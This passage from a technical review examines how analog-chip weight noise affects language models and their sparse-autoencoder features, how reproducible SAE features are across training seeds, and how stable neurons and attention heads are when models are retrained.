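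The noise also affected refusal, a behaviour that safety researchers care about. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful prompts without noise and 73% with it, and it also refused fewer harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-1B refused about as many harmful prompts with noise as without it, so noise doesn't reduce refusals in every model.

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran part of the computation on real hardware, a cluster of 16 chips with flash memory. The chips performed the large matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and digital processors did everything else. In their noise model, the error in a weight $\theta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $k|\theta| + b$. For simulations on ordinary processors they dropped the constant $b$, which leaves

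$$\tilde\theta = \theta\,(1 + \sigma Z),$$

where $Z$ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. They drew one set of errors per simulated chip and kept it for every question and every token.

They estimated that the real chips have an effective noise $\sigma$ of 0.15, or 15% of each weight. At that level, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.748 to 0.512, while LLaDA-8B's fell only from 0.702 to 0.628. Llama-3 writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens, so an early error affects everything that follows. LLaDA starts from masked text and fills in the positions it is most confident about first, leaving the uncertain ones until more context is available.

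To test this explanation, Feng and colleagues forced small models of the same type as LLaDA to commit to a token early or late. In a model with 45 million weights, delaying commitment by eight rounds reduced later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265. This suggests that much of Llama-3's loss on GSM8K comes from errors that multiply over a long answer, so losing a third of the correct answers doesn't imply that a third of the model's internal computation has broken down.

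### Making models tolerate the noise

Noise-aware training adds noise to a model's weights during training so that the model learns to tolerate it. Büchel and colleagues had each original model generate 20 billion tokens and trained a copy to reproduce the original's predictions on them. At every step they added Gaussian noise to the copy's weights, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each channel, and then applied the update to the clean weights. They also clipped any weight more than a few standard deviations from zero.

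In one test on Phi-3-mini, clipping the weights improved accuracy under PCM noise by 2.5 percentage points, and adding noise during training contributed another 0.5. The largest weight in a channel gets the highest conductance, and all the others are scaled to match. Clipping a few very large weights therefore lets the rest use higher conductances, where the error is smaller in proportion to the weight.

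Karfakis and Gupta obtain a similar benefit without any training. They rewrite each multiplication $Wx$ as

$$Wx = R_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,\big(R_{\text{out}} W R_{\text{in}}^{\top}\big)\,\big(R_{\text{in}}(x-\mu)\big) + W\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average input and the two $R$ matrices are rotations. The array stores the rotated weights in the middle, and digital circuits do the rest. In exact arithmetic the two sides are equal. On a noisy array the right-hand side is more accurate, because the rotations spread large weights over many devices. For example, a rotation can turn the four weights 4, 0, 0, 0 into 2, 2, 2, 2. If the error in each device is 3% of the largest weight, it falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and undoing the rotation does not increase the total error.

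In simulations of another memory technology, ReRAM, with 6-bit output converters, this method raised the average score of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, from 27.0% to 72.2% one day after programming, compared with 74.4% for the digital model. Smaller language models recovered less. In a reproduction of Büchel and colleagues' set-up, the method came within 1.3 points of noise-aware training on Phi-3-mini and within 2.7 points on Llama-3.2-1B.

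Noise-aware training produces a new network, so features found in the original may have moved before the model runs on a chip. The rotations don't change the function the network computes, and Karfakis and Gupta undo them before each block adds its output to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the digital model's residual stream should therefore still fit, apart from whatever noise remains.

### Placing analog noise on the rounding scale

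Duan's experiment shows how many features survive a given amount of rounding. Converting analog noise to an equivalent amount of rounding, in bits, would help apply that result to analog hardware. The conversion below is an original estimate, not a published result.

Suppose every weight gets a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is $s$ times the weight's size. The average relative error is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,s$, or about $0.8s$. For the 15% noise on Feng and colleagues' chips, this is 12%, which falls between the average errors Duan reports for rounding to 5 bits (10.0%) and 4 bits (21.4%). The table with Duan's errors does not name a model, but the perplexities listed with it match Gemma's. Noise of 3% gives an average error of 2.4%, the same as rounding to 7 bits.

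Cosine similarity gives a second way to convert noise to a bit width. The noise is nearly at right angles to the original weights and $s$ times as long, so the similarity between the noisy and original weights is about $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$. For 15% noise this is 0.989, between Duan's 0.996 at 5 bits and 0.981 at 4 bits. For 3% noise it is 0.9996, between 0.9997 at 7 bits and 0.9990 at 6 bits.

Both methods equate 15% noise with a precision between 4 and 5 bits, and 3% noise with 6 to 7 bits. On Duan's curve for Gemma, 12 to 28% of features would survive 15% noise and 51 to 81% would survive 3% noise. Feng and colleagues give 3% as the most noise Llama-3-8B can tolerate if its relative loss in performance is provisionally limited to 2%. A chip that met this standard could still degrade a fifth to a half of the features.

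PCM noise comes out in a similar place. Karfakis and Gupta define the effective precision of noisy weights as

$$b_{\text{eff}} = \log_2 \frac{2\,w_{\max}}{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma_w},$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight and $\sigma_w$ is the typical error. For an image model one day after programming, they found 4.27 bits on PCM and 4.14 on ReRAM. Duan's 4-bit grid scores 3.8 by the same formula and the 5-bit grid 4.9. Büchel and colleagues' results agree with this. Their retrained Phi-3-mini averaged 66.2% with PCM noise and 66.6% after simple rounding to 4 bits.

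### How far to trust the estimate

The main weakness of this comparison is that rounding and proportional noise damage different weights. Rounding to 4 bits zeroes every weight smaller than about 7% of the largest weight in its channel, while 15% noise leaves small weights within roughly 15% of their original values. Two models can therefore have the same average error even though only one has lost its small weights.

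There is some evidence that this makes proportional noise less harmful. Büchel and colleagues found that training with proportional noise did not improve robustness to PCM noise, while training with noise of the same size on every weight in a channel did. They suggest that large weights are already robust enough and that small ones need protection.

Results from Feng and colleagues' smaller models support the same conclusion. With 15% noise, the loss of a conventional language model with 125 million weights rose from 3.183 to 3.207, a 2.4% increase in perplexity. For a model with 45 million weights, the increase was 4%. The perplexity of Duan's Pythia-70M, which is between them in size, rose 2% at 7 bits and 15% at 6 bits. Judged by perplexity, 15% analog noise resembles rounding to between 6 and 7 bits, and 62 to 86% of Pythia's features survived such rounding.

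This estimate is far more optimistic than the one from weight errors, and neither is clearly right. Perplexity can miss damage to features, and Pythia may be more fragile than Feng and colleagues' models. The weight-error estimate relies on Duan's Gemma results, which may exaggerate the damage because the model predicted text very badly even before rounding. Feature survival also differed widely between the two Pythia layers Duan tested.

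The estimate for PCM is probably safer, because PCM noise affects small weights too and so resembles rounding more closely, but it could be too favourable. Karfakis and Gupta measure the error against the largest weight in a whole array, while Duan fits the rounding grid to each channel, so the same number of effective bits can mean a larger error for a typical weight in PCM. Duan also left the activations unrounded, whereas an analog chip's converters round them at every layer.

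Rotating the weights should help features survive. In the two models that Karfakis and Gupta examined, rotation reduced the ratio of the largest weights to typical ones by factors of 2.5 and 2.9. If the error in each device stayed the same, this would add about 1.3 to 1.5 bits of precision. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, since PCM devices with higher conductances have larger errors.

### Has anyone tracked features or circuits under weight noise?

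No published experiment seems to have added Gaussian or device noise to a language model's weights and then tracked its SAE features, individual attention heads or circuits, although a little-known study of circuits may well exist. The feature experiment would take little work, because Duan's procedure needs only a model with altered weights, and Büchel and colleagues have published a formula for realistic noise.

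The closest work, *ABNAT* (2026), reports that analog noise changes where attention heads attend, that the change differs between heads, and that it accumulates with depth. It also warns that ordinary noise-aware training may restore a model's answers while leaving it to compute them differently from the clean model. A training method that also targets attention reduced the change in attention by 86% and improved accuracy under noise by up to 11 percentage points.

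If the warning is right, good benchmark scores after noise-aware training are poor evidence that a circuit has survived. Unchanged attention patterns aren't conclusive either, because a head can attend to the same token as before but copy different information from it.

*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates chips with errors in the weights, but concentrates on noise in the keys and values, the activations that attention heads store for earlier tokens. In one example, this noise reduced the cosine similarity between the noisy and clean attention maps to 0.52, and much of the attention that normally goes to the marker at the start of the text spread to other tokens. Storing the keys and values for the first 8 and most recent 120 tokens digitally raised the similarity to 0.93. An induction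 head depends on attending to exactly the right earlier token, so this kind of noise could disrupt it even on a chip with no weight errors.

An older method uses weight noise to improve explanations. In *NoiseGrad* (2021), Bykov, Hedström and colleagues worked with heat maps that show which parts of an input most affected a network's answer. They multiplied each weight by a random factor close to 1, computed the heat map, repeated this with new random factors and averaged the results:

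$$\bar{E}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(x;\, W \odot \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2).$$

Here $E$ is the heat map for input $x$, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its own factor. Feng, Ye and colleagues' simulations use the same kind of noise.

The averaged maps scored better than single maps on several measures of quality, which suggests that maps from different noisy copies have a good deal in common. But averaging hides how much each copy differs from the rest, and someone with a single analog chip has only one copy. Running that chip many times averages out the read noise but not the programming noise.

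## Do the same features appear when the sparse autoencoder is trained again?

A feature found with one SAE may depend on the random seed used to train it, even if the network's weights don't change. Researchers test this by training a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed and looking for the first SAE's features in it.

### Matching two dictionaries

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B, even if several features in A share the same match. One-to-one matching, which Paulo and Belrose use, pairs each feature with a different partner to maximise the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently, so the method is often called Hungarian matching.

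Suppose two small dictionaries have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs features A1 and A2 from one training run with the same feature, B1, from the other, and both pairs pass a similarity threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their total similarity is 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the other pairing. The similarity between A2 and B2 is only 0.3, so only half the features match.

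The two rules rarely disagree this much on real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that, for most features, the one-to-one partner is also the nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two rules match.

Paulo and Belrose's other requirement, that encoder directions match as well as decoder directions, can matter far more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of features had a close decoder match in another run, but only 1.7% met the full requirement.

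### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth feed-forward block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features, even though they were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The Pythia features fell into two groups by similarity. Some had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while the others, called "orphans", were matched with largely unrelated features.

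Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, bringing the total to nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

Some orphans have clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately where the feature fires. Its partner in the second SAE responds to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two is 0.10. A feature's absence from one SAE therefore does not show that the model lacks it.

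Gerasimov and colleagues used many more seeds. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each feature $i$ in one SAE, they counted the number $X_i$ of other SAEs with a decoder direction at a similarity of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is then

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

A feature with a match in 76 of the other 95 SAEs scores 0.8. The average score was about 0.75, but most features scored near 0 or 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half of the features were stable and about a tenth were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

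### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The average reappearance probability is the share of one SAE's features that another SAE would match on average, so it is the same kind of measure as Paulo and Belrose's percentages. The experiments behind the figures differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
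| Features in the dictionary | about 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Activations | Feed-forward block | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
| What has to match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Matching rule | One-to-one | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
| Average share matched | 30% | 42% | 75% |

The stricter matching rule can only lower the share. Dictionary size probably contributes too, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries on Pythia. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that five training runs of an SAE with only 15 features agreed on 93.3% of the features on average.

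The effect of dictionary size varies, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues made the dictionary four times as large, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, 81% of a standard ReLU SAE's features were stable and almost none were unstable. A TopK SAE that used about as many features per token had 52% stable features and 10% unstable ones. However, the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, capturing 83% of their variation compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

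Allowing more features per token makes TopK SAEs less stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $k$, the number of features allowed per token. With $k = 64$, 64% of features had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with $k = 128$ and 3% with $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

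Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached the opposite conclusion to Paulo and Belrose about SAE types. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs agreed better across seeds than their ReLU SAEs, with an average similarity of 0.80 between partners. They had searched for the settings that gave each type its best consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. An average similarity is also hard to compare with a percentage of shared features. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note the conflict and mention that the number of features that never fire may explain it. Song and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because their ReLU SAE had many more features that hardly ever fired, and these lowered its average.

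Results can differ widely even on the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% of the features in ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M had a close decoder match in another run, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 64% had a match in both. Two possible reasons are dictionary size, which was twice as large in Jedryszek and Crook's study, and training length. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

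These figures may overstate how consistently features would reappear in a full replication. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed the SAE's starting weights but kept the training data in the same order. Another lab repeating the work would probably change the data order too.

### One space, two sets of directions

A low similarity between two dictionaries doesn't always mean that they contain different information. In a space of four dimensions, one SAE might learn the four axes $e_1, \dots, e_4$, and another might learn these directions, which form a Hadamard basis:

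$$h_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad h_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad h_3 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad h_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each of these vectors has length 1 and is perpendicular to the other three, so together they span the whole space, just as the axes do. The cosine between any axis and any $h_i$ is either 0.5 or −0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no features under either matching rule, although any activation written in one set of directions can be rewritten exactly in the other. For example,

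$$(3,1,0,0) = 3e_1 + e_2 = 2h_1 + h_2 + 2h_3 + h_4.$$

An average similarity can hide this situation. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity of about 0.5 between TopK SAEs trained on the vision model DINOv2. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the features return and half are new. But the axes and the Hadamard basis also have an average absolute similarity of 0.5, even though they span the same space and none of their directions match. The two separate groups that Paulo and Belrose saw on Pythia are closer to Fel and colleagues' reading than to this example.

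Training would usually favour one of the two bases. The activation $(3,1,0,0)$ needs two non-zero strengths with a total of 4 along the axes, but four with a total of 6 in the Hadamard basis, so a penalty on total strength favours the axes. For the SAE to have no preference, the two totals must be equal on average over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i |e_i \cdot x| = \mathbb{E}\sum_i |h_i \cdot x|.$$

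The absolute values appear because an SAE's strengths cannot be negative, so each dictionary needs a second entry for the opposite of each direction. A TopK SAE has no penalty on the strengths, so training favors neither basis if keeping only the $k$ largest strengths leaves the same average error in both.

Data can meet these conditions in very different ways. If the activations are spread equally in every direction, every rotated set of axes is equally good, and a larger dictionary would not change that.

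Alternatively, half the inputs might each lie along a single axis and the other half along a single Hadamard direction. If all inputs have length 1, either basis needs a total strength of 1 on its own half and 2 on the other, so both average 1.5. They tie because the dictionary has room for only one basis. A dictionary with both sets of directions would do better, needing a total strength of only 1 on every input.

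Song and colleagues use a theorem that gives conditions under which two SAEs that reconstruct the data perfectly must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and two different sums of that kind must never give the same activation. The data must also contain enough combinations of features.

For a dictionary of $d$ features, the theorem requires $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples. With 16 features and $k = 3$, this is 940,800. With 16,384 features and $k = 64$, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, it is more than $10^{360}$, which no data set could contain. But SAEs can closely recover the true features from far fewer examples. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 artificial features, TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 random examples learned directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to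 the true ones.

The condition that different sums must give different activations fails when many features lie in a few dimensions. In a plane, for example, one of any three directions can be written as a combination of the other two. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial data set in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

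### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues think that something similar happens in GPT-2, with both runs finding the same region of activation space but dividing it into different directions. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that a set of directions uses. In samples of equal size, stable features used about 80% of the available dimensions, while unstable ones used 59 to 65%. The space spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own space did.

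However, the region is much larger than the plane in the artificial data. It spans 59% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream, or about 450. The measurements are consistent with an arbitrary choice of directions inside a shared region, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show this accounts for every unstable feature.

They also tested how much the unstable features matter by masking them, which means setting their strengths to zero. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still did far less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, so frequency cannot explain the gap.

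Unstable features seem to mostly track spelling, judging by their automatically generated descriptions. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tro", while a stable one responds to "no longer" and related expressions.

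Losing such features is tolerable for someone who wants to explain most of what a model does. But the masking tests measured average effects, and a feature with a negligible average effect could still matter on the few inputs where it activates.

### Which features are at risk

Rare features vary more across seeds. Song and colleagues grouped the features of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by how often they fire. Features in the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, compared with 0.96 in the most frequent group. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes frequent and semantically clear features as typically stable.

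How often a feature fires is still a poor guide to whether that particular feature will reappear. Song and colleagues' extreme frequency groups contained only 160 of more than 16,000 features, and the largest group, in the middle of the range, had an average similarity of 0.84. Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that fire more often than features shared by all nine SAEs.

Lim and colleagues tried to predict feature stability from a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a classifier that used only frequency ranked the stable one higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding five other statistics raised this to 87%.

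The best single statistic was neighbour crowding, a feature's average similarity to the ten closest directions in its own dictionary. It achieved 82% on its own, and more crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because an SAE seems to have more freedom to choose its directions in a crowded region.

A feature in a crowded region might match a nearby direction by luck, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fire. The median correlation between a stable feature and its best match was 0.90, while for the second-best match it was at most 0.03. Stable features therefore seem to be the same features in both runs. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' account of shared regions, which concerns the features that fail to match.

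Rounding puts different features at risk than retraining does. In Duan's experiment, features that fired frequently failed more often after rounding. A rare feature gets few updates in training, so its direction may depend heavily on its initial direction, whereas rounding disturbs the strengths of features the SAE has already learned. Strong activation seems to help in both cases. Features with high peak activations survived rounding better in Duan's data, and very strong activations were more common among stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. A feature that fires rarely but strongly could therefore survive rounding but not retraining with a different seed.

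### Remedies and false stability

Fel and colleagues tried to make SAEs more stable by restricting the directions they can learn. In their archetypal SAE, every direction is a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from such an average. They reported much better agreement between runs than for ordinary SAEs, with similar reconstruction quality.

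Brzozowski and Chung traced this agreement to how the SAE was initialized. The method groups the activations into clusters and uses the cluster centres as the SAE's initial decoder directions. The centres were the same for every seed, so two runs started with identical directions. They then initialized an ordinary TopK SAE the same way. The table shows the average distance between the partners in two runs, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

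| SAE | Starting directions | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Different in each run | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal | Same in both runs | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary TopK | Same in both runs | 0.068 | 0.112 |

With the same starting directions, the ordinary SAE was more consistent across runs than the archetypal one. In another test on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random start. Over 50 million tokens, the distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in another run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to about 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. They used one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, so archetypal SAEs might do better elsewhere, but the published agreement is not evidence that they converge.

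Brzozowski and Chung recommend measuring the distance between runs throughout training. If it starts high and falls, the data are pulling the runs together.

They describe a second way to get false agreement. If the activations are much further from zero than from each other, the directions that point towards them are all similar. On Pythia, the average similarity between different cluster centres was 0.36, and it dropped to almost zero after they subtracted the mean activation.

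Other kinds of SAE besides archetypal ones sometimes share a starting point too, as in Borobia and colleagues' pruning experiment. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this is why another group was able to match features between neighbouring layers.

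Pooling features from independent runs avoids the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. On standard benchmarks, its features were slightly easier to describe, scoring 0.85 against the ordinary SAE's 0.82, but it did slightly worse on two tests of targeted changes to the model.

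This requires extra training runs, although a modest number was enough. Some of the chosen features became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions are somewhat useful for reconstruction.

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the training objective. On Pythia-70M, this raised the percentage of live features that were strictly shared between training runs (roughly, those whose encoder and decoder directions agree to some extent) from under 2% to about 35%.

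The penalty also left about 90% of the features dead. With $k = 40$, the number of live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

They also report that the penalty doubled the success rate of steering, from 6.3% to 13.0%. To steer, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations, and a language model judged whether the text moved towards the feature's meaning. Both rates cover only features with a valid description. All 300 sampled features had a valid description without the penalty, compared with 185 of 300 with it. If features without one count as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

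### True features or a useful decomposition?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because better training can make separate runs agree on most features.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of why SAEs might disagree even if true features exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very long list. A dictionary with $m$ entries has no room for the whole list, but if its reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible, it must approximately contain every atom $i$ that is common enough:

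$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, with the atoms sorted from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. $T(m)$ is the average number of atoms present per input, excluding the $m$ most common. Two runs should therefore agree on the common atoms, but the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement on rare ones. The theorem also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. If every tree in the data stood beside a sidewalk, training would not push an SAE to learn "tree" and "sidewalk" separately.

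Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs of different sizes and looked for features from the small ones in the large ones. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different data shared 26 to 59% of their directions. The share was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Features that reappear when the dictionary size or data changes are unlikely to depend on one random seed.

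Agreement between SAEs is imperfect evidence that their features are correct, though. Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many entries as there were true features in an artificial data set. Its directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but two such SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other, because several entries could represent the same feature equally well. Agreement can therefore be low even when each SAE closely matches the true features. Two SAEs could also agree perfectly but both be wrong, for example if both merged "tree" and "sidewalk" into one feature.

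The evidence suggests that SAE features are not arbitrary, but that a single run does not recover all the true ones. Half of the SAE features in GPT-2 reappear in at least 95% of runs, while few do when GPT-2's weights are random. However, an interpretable feature, such as the Supreme Court feature, can appear in one run and be missing from the next.

Researchers still disagree about what the features that fail to return are. If they are rare atoms, larger dictionaries should eventually recover them. If they are arbitrary directions within a shared region, a larger dictionary would just divide the region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability fell as the dictionary grew for GPT-2 at layer 4, which fits the first explanation, but rose sharply for Pythia-160M at layer 7, which does not fit it.

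## Do the same neurons, attention heads and features appear when the model is trained again?

Two SAEs often learn different features even when they are trained on the same activations from the same model. When the model itself is retrained from a new seed, researchers also have to match the parts of the two networks before they can tell whether anything has reappeared.

### Why units must be matched first

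Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden neurons:

$$y = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose a network has two neurons, the first responding to positive inputs and the second to negative ones. If they swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function, but its first neuron now responds to negative inputs. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ equivalent orderings, which for the 4,096 neurons in each layer of GPT2-medium is more than $10^{13{,}000}$. Nothing in training favors one ordering over another, so the numbering of neurons is as arbitrary as the order of entries in an SAE's dictionary. The attention heads in a layer can swap places in the same way.

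The residual stream can be rearranged in even more ways because it only adds up its inputs. Rotating all its directions can leave the network's outputs unchanged, as with the transformations that Elhage and colleagues described. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so spreading its job over a mixture of neurons usually changes the outputs. Researchers can therefore match neurons and heads one by one, but they have to align residual streams as a whole or use a measure that ignores rotation.

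In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks of the same design from different seeds. All four had accuracies between 58.6 and 58.9%. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to a large set of images and paired the neurons of two networks by the correlation between their responses. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% over the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

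A neuron with no single match in another network may still correspond to a group of neurons there. For example, one network might represent faces with six neurons and another with five, leaving one unmatched. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. An average of 4.7 neurons gave a reasonable prediction in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that networks learn the same small subspaces but divide them into different directions, much as Gerasimov and colleagues later argued for unstable SAE features. The evidence covers only the first two layers. In deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with every neuron available.

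### Universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues carried out a similar search in language models. They ran five versions of GPT-2, trained from different seeds, on 100 million tokens and looked for each neuron's most correlated partner in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best partner can look good by luck. They therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, and subtracted the result:

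$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right).$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best correlations in the other four models average 0.75 and its best correlations with random mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, although they say no threshold is principled.

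By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium are universal, or about 1.3%. The share is similar in Pythia-160M and is 4.2% in GPT2-small. A neuron with a close match in one of the other models usually has one in all of them. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally activate strongly, as expected if each tracks a single property. Some respond to a particular letter, others to a comma in the previous token or to medical text. One makes the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050.

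Two models with a low share of universal neurons could still represent the same properties, because each could mix those properties differently in its neurons.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when universal neurons appear and what they do. They examined five GPT2-small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and found that 4.7%, 5.6% and 5.7% of neurons were universal, so most of the universal neurons had appeared by the first check. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one check were still universal at the next, and over 90% were in the last two layers.

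The researchers also set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, especially when they did this in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions little. This is hard to believe as stated, because it would mean that GPT2-small barely needs about 94% of its neurons. The method description mentions "control" neurons, so they may have removed only a sample of the non-universal neurons.

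Even with samples of equal size, the comparison would favour universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons have unusually large weights, and removing a neuron with large weights tends to do more damage whether or not other models have a similar neuron. A fairer control would match neurons by layer and weight size. Nandan and colleagues give good evidence that universal neurons appear early and persist, but weaker evidence that they matter more because they are universal.

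### Attention heads across 1,210 networks

Circuits in language models usually consist largely of attention heads, so their stability matters more directly for circuit findings. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 architectures repeatedly from different seeds, for a total of 1,210 networks. Twenty-four were small models, each trained 50 times, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward blocks, and with one of two training algorithms. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT2-small, each trained five times.

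To compare two heads, they ran both models on the same 100 prompts and recorded each head's attention pattern, a table of how much attention every token pays to each token up to and including itself. Such tables are directly comparable between models because their rows and columns stand for tokens. The score for a head $h$ takes four steps:

1. For each prompt, flatten the two heads' tables into vectors and compute their cosine similarity.
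2. Average the similarity over the 100 prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in the same layer of the other model and keep the highest average.
4. Average that highest value over all the other retrained models.

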